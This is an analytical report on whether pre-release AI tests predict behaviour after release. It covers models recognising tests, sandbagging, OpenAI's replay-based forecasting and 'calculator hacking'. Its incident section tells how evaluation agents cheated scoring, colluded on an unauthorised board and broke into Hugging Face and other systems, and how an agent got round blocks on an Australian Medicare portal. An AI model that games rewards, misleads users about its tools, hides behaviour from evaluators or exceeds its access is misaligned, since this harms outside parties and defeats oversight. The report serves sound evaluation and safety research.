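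This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. If a laboratory reports in April that its model can't carry out a cyberattack, it has shown only that its staff couldn't get the model to do so with the tools they had at the time. Outsiders with more time and newer tools may succeed in September. Bengio and colleagues observe that results depend heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system can't do something dangerous. Evaluators can partly allow for this by giving the model ample computing power and good tools during the test, but they can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet.

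### Effects that build up

Most tests cover one exchange or one short task at a time, so they can miss errors that are more common in longer tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that makes one error per 1,000 steps on average will make at least one in about 39% of 500-step tasks, but in only about 1% of ten-step tests.

People also adapt to the systems they use. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives a bad answer once in 1,000 conversations, and a pharmacist who reviews its answers catches nine out of ten bad ones. One bad answer in 10,000 conversations then reaches a customer. After six months of mostly good answers, the pharmacist skims and catches only half. Five times as many bad answers now reach customers, although the assistant is as accurate as it was when it passed its tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how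 well people performed with its help. Vadlamani and colleagues write that there are no good benchmarks for this kind of interaction.

Other effects depend on how many organisations use the same model. A small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can cause problems in all of them at once. A customer who doubts the pharmacy's answer might check it with a second chatbot, without knowing that both run on the same model. Even separately developed models may share weaknesses because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they seem to process information in similar ways. Even a careful test of one product doesn't measure these effects.

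### When a model recognises the test

All the calculations above assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. Evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed twelve models records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the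 newest in each family scored highest.

These figures describe what a model can do when someone asks it directly. They don't show how often a model considers the matter unprompted, and still less whether it then acts differently. Some researchers estimate how often it happens unprompted by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Their results vary enormously:

- Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of its runs in scenarios about scheming.
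- Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
- Across 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, Inkling and two Qwen models exceeded 5% in at least one.
- In tests of whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the rate at "extremely low".

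These rates can't be ranked because the models and scenarios differ. A low rate is also weak evidence that a model can't recognize a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with downloadable weights and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Yet in all six, the model's internal activity could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance, and it bore little relation to what the model wrote. Some of that internal difference may reflect the style of the prompts, since test questions rarely read like everyday chat.

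Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios that tempted it to. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on models with downloadable weights in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

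Models may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on such tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Because the researchers supplied this motive, the experiments show that sandbagging is possible but not how common it is in ordinary testing. Tests could also overstate risk. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a test than in use because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

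If awareness of being tested does change behaviour, adding more tests of the same kind won't help. The rule of three would still give a valid upper limit on the failure rate, but only under test conditions. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, thousands of answers reveal little more than that strategy.

### What better testing could reduce

Developers can do more about unrepresentative prompts than about the other reasons tests miss problems. A company that already runs a popular chatbot can test its next model on a sample of past conversations, with suitable privacy protections, and weight the results if it expects a different mix of users. A new company has no such conversations, but it could collect some in a limited trial. Using these conversations and red teams from different backgrounds helps tests cover more kinds of failure, but there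 will always be some that no one has seen.

More tests also help with rare failures, but halving the upper limit on the estimated failure rate takes twice as many tests without a failure. Targeted searches need fewer tests when testers already know what sort of failure they are looking for. Tests that look more like real use should reduce evaluation awareness, but developers would be working against a trend, since newer models are better at recognizing tests in *EvalDetectBench*.

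Tests before release mostly can't cover later changes to a system or its interactions with people and tools. A tester can simulate a long conversation or a careless pharmacist, but she can't examine the instructions the system will be given next year, a tool that a customer hasn't connected yet, or habits that people will form over months. Repeating the tests after each update would catch some of these problems, but those tests would take place after release.

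### What early tests are for

Some questions about a model have to be answered before anyone has access to it. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, waiting for the first incident report would be reckless, especially if the model's weights are public. The rarity of a failure matters much less for such questions, because a single demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, as long as it is reliable enough to rule out a fluke. A million harmless conversations would provide almost no evidence about whether the model has that ability.

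A test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem, and developers have sometimes acted accordingly. In 2025 several had no proof that their new models were dangerous but released them with extra safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests were useful because the developers treated an uncertain result as a reason for caution.

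## How well do pre-release tests predict behaviour after release?

Checking whether a test predicts real behaviour requires counting the same misbehaviour in the same way before and after release. Such comparisons are rare because normally only the developer has both the unreleased model and users' later conversations with it. OpenAI announced the largest one in June 2026. The nearest equivalents from outside the AI laboratories come from medicine, and they compare test results with real use more loosely.

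### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests an unreleased model on real conversations that users had with a released one. Software removes identifying details, and the researchers pick conversations at random, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if a ChatGPT conversation is cut off after the user's third question about a tax form, the new model receives the first two questions with the old model's answers, and then answers the third itself.

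GPT-5 Thinking, an existing OpenAI model, checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violence or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is its prevalence, and its prevalence in the replayed conversations is the forecast. After release, the researchers use GPT-5 Thinking, with the same instructions, to measure prevalence in the new model's real conversations and compare it with the forecast. A separate automated audit searches the replayed conversations for misbehaviour that isn't on the list.

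The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results only for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

They compared the method with two simpler ones. One was a test OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

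### Rising or falling

The simplest thing to predict is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. In the categories that both tests covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those the difficult prompts didn't cover, replaying was right in 84% of cases with changes this large.

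Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts on that topic produced no failures in any of the four models, so the test showed no change between models. In real use, the rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Both methods forecast a fall in sexual content with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and a developer can't identify them before release because it doesn't yet know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, replaying predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts did so in 16 (59%). These figures are a better guide to how much a developer could rely on the forecasts when deciding whether to release, although a wrong direction matters less when the change is small.

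The method also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7.

### Did it beat assuming no change?

For GPT-5.4, the assumption that nothing would change was hard to beat. Replaying gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If *p* is the forecast rate and *k* the observed rate, the score per reply is

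−[*k* ln *p* + (1 − *k*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and a lower score is better. A forecast that puts *p* far below *k* gets a heavy penalty, because it treats something that did happen as nearly impossible.

The researchers changed the forecasts once and corrected the analysis afterwards, and the results depend on the version used. Each *p*-value below is the probability of a result at least as favourable to replaying if replaying had no real advantage. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

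| Version | When the researchers fixed it | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 20 April, after release but before they saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After they saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Replaying never clearly beat the assumption of no change, and the only forecasts OpenAI filed before release did not clearly beat either rival. The paper warns against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because the last corrections came after the results were known. OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered and does not mention the April revision.

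One correction fixed GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts, which someone had copied into the analysis as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was, and correcting it accounts for almost all of the move from 0.20 to 0.66. The scoring method gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so a poor forecast for invented facts can outweigh good forecasts for extremism or sexual content involving minors. With invented facts left out, replaying would have had the better average.

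Assuming no change works well when rates change little, as they did in many categories between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but a developer can never use it to predict that a new model will be worse. Replaying gave the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Calculator hacking

The table compares the rates per 100,000 replies for some of the best and worst GPT-5.4 forecasts.

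| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows where the method was most useful. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done, or invented results from them, about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replayed conversations showed nearly all of the increase.

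The worst miss was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. If a user asks for 17% of 2,340, for example, the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator and then behaves as though it had searched the web. The answer may well be right, but a user who thinks the model looked something up has been misled about where the answer came from. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

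OpenAI forecast that calculator hacking would become much rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became more than three times as common. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. In 10 million replies, a developer would have expected 170 cases and got 3,520.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. A replay that matched real use exactly would have produced the same rates. For calculator hacking and most of the other large errors, the rates differed, which suggested that the replay software differed from the live system. The researchers estimate that with a perfect match their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and they say they have since fixed the main problem they suspected. Their explanation is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a browsing tool, but they reached it after seeing the errors, and only a forecast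 for a later model can show whether the fix worked.

The method did better at finding a new misbehaviour than at measuring its rate. The researchers' automated audit of replayed conversations for GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking, so it could have alerted OpenAI before that release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4 they concluded that no new kind of misalignment had occurred in ChatGPT more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur nearly 300 times in 10 million replies.

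### Conversations that don't look like tests

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. As in *EvalDetectBench*, the researchers had a model sort records into tests and real use. They used GPT-5.2 and records of its own work. It classed as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every ordinary set of tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

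The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it was being overseen. These signs appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests but in 0.12% of real conversations. The replayed conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use on this measure, on explicit remarks about being tested, and on the model's guesses about where records came from.

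That is a large improvement on ordinary tests, but the comparison was easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations, and a capable model might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

### Agents and their tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. An agent that writes software may read hundreds of files, run commands and send requests to other computers, and each step depends on what the previous one returned. Letting an unreleased agent repeat these steps on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict.

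OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools by generating plausible responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help: the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model had no help, and in 49.5% when it had all four kinds, which is about what the third model would get by guessing.

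The result shows that simulated sessions can look real to a model, but not that they forecast its behaviour accurately. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real staff use. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour in staff use. Simulating sessions is still a promising way to check an agent before a developer's own staff start relying on it.

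### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time.

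*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) covers a larger group of OpenAI models in more detail. It uses public conversations from WildChat, which are short. About two-thirds of those in the study had no more than two user messages. These conversations predicted ordinary chat failures fairly well, but the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use. Public chats are therefore least useful for predicting the behaviour of systems that work with tools, which can also do the most damage.

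### The developer marked its own work

The ChatGPT forecasts don't cover business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, or anything sent through the programming interface that other companies use to build products. They also leave out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. If the pharmacy assistant from earlier sections ran on an OpenAI model, its conversations would go through that interface, so the study would include none of them.

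OpenAI also built the models, chose the categories, ran the grader and published the results. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide errors. If the grader misses half the invented facts, both the forecast and the rate measured after release will be about half the true rate, so the forecast will still look accurate. The researchers had checked their graders in earlier work, but they acknowledge that catching deception often depends on reading a model's reasoning, which future models may write out less openly.

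Independent graders could help show how often the automated grader is wrong. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used such graders in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics then assessed the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Few developers could afford to have physicians check 700,000 conversations, the number in the GPT-5.4 sample, but they could pay outsiders to check a few thousand.

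### Test scores and results in medicine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 medical interactions as evidence against relying on benchmarks, but the study is weaker evidence than the citation suggests. The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, had 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians assess successive versions of a telephone agent that handles patient education, follow-up calls and administration but doesn't diagnose. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38%. The study's abstract gives no benchmark scores to compare with these figures.

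The calls also probably did not come from real use. The agent's maker, Hippocratic AI, ran the study, and its chief medical officer reports 307,038 calls in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025). The company's *Clinical Research* page describes them as real patient calls, but according to its later paper, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians made them to test the agent before its release. The later account is more plausible, because it would be reckless to let patients rely on a version that gave wrong advice one time in five. If it is correct, the study is a very large pre-release evaluation and provides little evidence of how well such evaluations predict real use.

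In the newer paper's data from live calls, Hippocratic AI's main model made medication errors at a rate of 3.1%, while the complete product, in which more than thirty other models check the main one, had a rate of 0.01%. These are the company's own figures and may make the product look better than it is. But a gap of that size suggests that a test of the model alone can be a poor guide to the product built on it, and in this case would have greatly overstated the product's error rate.

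Language models now often outscore doctors on medical benchmarks. *AI in the Exam Room* (Carmouche, 2025), a post on the blog of the healthcare company Lumeris, summarises a three-month field study of about 40,000 patient visits, in which a model built into the records system alerted staff to possible mistakes. The study recorded 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history. Benchmark scores alone could not have predicted the size of these benefits, which also depended on how often staff acted on the alerts.

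*The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of roughly 1,000 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not gone through clinical testing, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. This suggests that many of the faults could have been found early. It doesn't prove that clinical tests would have prevented the recalls, since untested devices may differ from tested ones in other ways.

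### How much better forecasting would help

Replaying past conversations with a new model addresses much of the complaint that pre-release tests are unrealistic. The prompts come from real users in roughly the proportions the new model will face, and models rarely identify them as tests. Smaller companies could do the same. For example, a software firm that has run a pharmacy assistant for six months could replay a few thousand past questions with the AI laboratory's new model and have a pharmacist mark the answers before deciding whether to switch.

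OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, that could still mean up to 50 cases. The company presents the method as an addition to deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and it would be a poor substitute for them.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that no earlier model had. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) compares this to drug trials, which can't show how people will use a drug for unapproved purposes. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in service than it did between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as rewritten standing instructions. A single forecast made before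 release can't match a rate that keeps changing, whatever the cause.

Forecasts are most valuable when the developer publishes and then checks them, because outsiders can see how wrong they were and how much to trust the next ones. No one requires OpenAI to do either. The check has to take place after release. If OpenAI had relied only on its forecast for GPT-5.4, it would have believed that calculator hacking had nearly disappeared.

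## Which recent failures did testing miss, and how were they found?

Few failures are discovered as neatly as OpenAI's poor forecast of calculator hacking. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented publicly in enough detail to show what the developer had tested, who noticed the problem and how long the discovery took. Only two involved products in public use. In the other three, AI agents broke into outsiders' computers during a developer's tests.

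| Case | What the developer had tested | Who noticed | How long it took | Would checks on a released product have caught it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Skills, safety and users' approval, but not flattery | Users and OpenAI | About three days | Yes, if they had included a measure of flattery |
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Hacking ability | Anthropic's threat intelligence team | Unknown | Monitoring of live use did catch it |
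| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | The attack happened during a test of hacking ability | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most five days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | No, the main model was never released |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | The break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability | Anthropic, searching old records | About three months for the earliest | No, they happened in tests |
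| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | The breach happened during an internal research exercise | OpenAI, searching old records | Up to 55 days | No, the agent was in internal use |

### A flattering update

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out an update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. People in the field call this sycophancy. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

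OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the many checks the update had passed. The company tested the model's maths, coding and conversation. Its safety tests looked mostly at harm that a malicious user might cause, but also at answers about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in a trial and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the product.

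The update scored well in testing, but some of the staff who had talked to the model thought it felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for its models discourage it. The company released the update despite the staff's unease.

The trial was small, but a worse fault was that OpenAI judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had also added a reward based on these ratings when training the update. The company suspects that this reward, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. A larger trial using the same ratings would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion, with more confidence.

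OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, and it finished about 24 hours later, five days after the episode began.

Three days is quick, and a daily measure of sycophancy might have cut that by one or two days. Applying the measure to the trial's conversations before the rollout would have helped more. Sending the update to 1% of users first would also have helped, since that would still have been about 5 million people a week. Neither precaution helps much if a company hasn't thought of measuring sycophancy, and then users' complaints may be the fastest signal available.

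User complaints reveal only the faults that users can see. Millions of people could tell that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, but calculator hacking could have continued for months without a complaint. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Espionage through customer accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of its Claude models, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had misled the model about the purpose of the work. It carried out 80 to 90% of the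 operation itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Anthropic's tests had detected the underlying ability, showing that its models' hacking skills were doubling every six months. But a laboratory test can't reveal that a particular group of spies will open accounts. At most, testers can check whether a model is easy to deceive in the ways they think of.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of the company's models, discovered the cyberattack, according to Anthropic's full report. The company then banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added software to spot similar abuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

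This case supports monitoring a system in live use, but it gives less support to continuous evaluation that scores a random sample of conversations. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 500 of them belong to a spying campaign, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 39% chance of including even one, and that one might look like ordinary security work. Investigators have a better chance of finding the campaign if they look for suspicious patterns across accounts and over time.

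Outsiders don't know how long the campaign had been running when Anthropic noticed it, or how many others the company missed. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, links 37 of Anthropic's labels for groups or cases to the company's September 2026 misuse report, compared with one for the earlier espionage report. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or fuller reporting.

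### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of how well several models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The company had left out many of the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use, as is usual in tests of ability.

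OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three outside researchers carried out that investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring software worked. OpenAI found that many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating but kept going because they expected a further check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

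The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own internal systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. The language models it uses to separate serious security alerts from daily noise flagged the attack within days. The company removed the intruders and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). When staff tried to investigate using commercial AI models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and unexpectedly blocked the requests. Staff analysed the attack with an openly available model instead.

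OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July about suspicious activity inside its network. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company learned that its agents were the attackers when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they were already revoked. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, Axios reported, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, OpenAI resumed its tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. The leaders who handled the July problem did not know what the team had seen in May.

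OpenAI therefore had some monitoring for about eight weeks before it understood what was happening, but it had no fixed response to a warning. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The company also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring.

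### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did.

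The models had to find hidden information in a fictional company's systems, and they treated any real systems they came across as part of the exercise. In one incident, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, malicious software ran on 15 real computers during the hour or so it was publicly available. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

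In these incidents, models did harm because they mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better once it recognises one. The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

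Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 10,000 runs at random would have had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing all six. Software can search every run once somebody knows what to look for, and Anthropic had a good description of the problem by then because a competitor had published one. Anthropic also says that checking the internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped find the problem sooner.

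### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got round blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that weren't public. This happened on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), while the agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

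Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the most detailed timeline, which comes from government emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and the public learned of it a few days later.

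The Australian government complained about an 84-day delay, in which OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and then about four weeks to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time to find it. The company attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response had not been good enough and that it was better to tell victims early, even with partial information.

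The government's own systems didn't detect the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would ask why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records for similar incidents, using roughly 7,000 specialised chips. Few smaller developers could pay for that, though they would also have far fewer records to search.

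### Harm without a release

The three agent cases are weak evidence that pre-release testing fails to predict how products behave, because the harm happened during the tests themselves. A duty to evaluate products after release would not have prevented that harm. OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first disclosure that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype it never intended to release. The cases are much stronger evidence for oversight of internal use. Under such oversight, someone outside the project would check that a test environment is sealed, watch the runs as they happen and have the authority to stop them.

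Public products may also be safer in this respect. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, and METR's investigation did not include checking OpenAI's technical report.

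OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face evaluation what such agents could do before any customer had the research model, and then deactivated the model. That information was valuable, and a defender of pre-release testing could say that the evaluation did its job. But Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part, bore part of the burden of obtaining it.

Of the three cases, the Medicare case is the closest to public use, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything and a customer might well ask a research agent the same question. Public models have safeguards that this agent lacked, but the case gives developers a reason to check, after release, how often their research agents ignore a website's restrictions.

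### Cases that nobody has reported

All five cases come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which looked for problems and published what they found. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose and might appear safer. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

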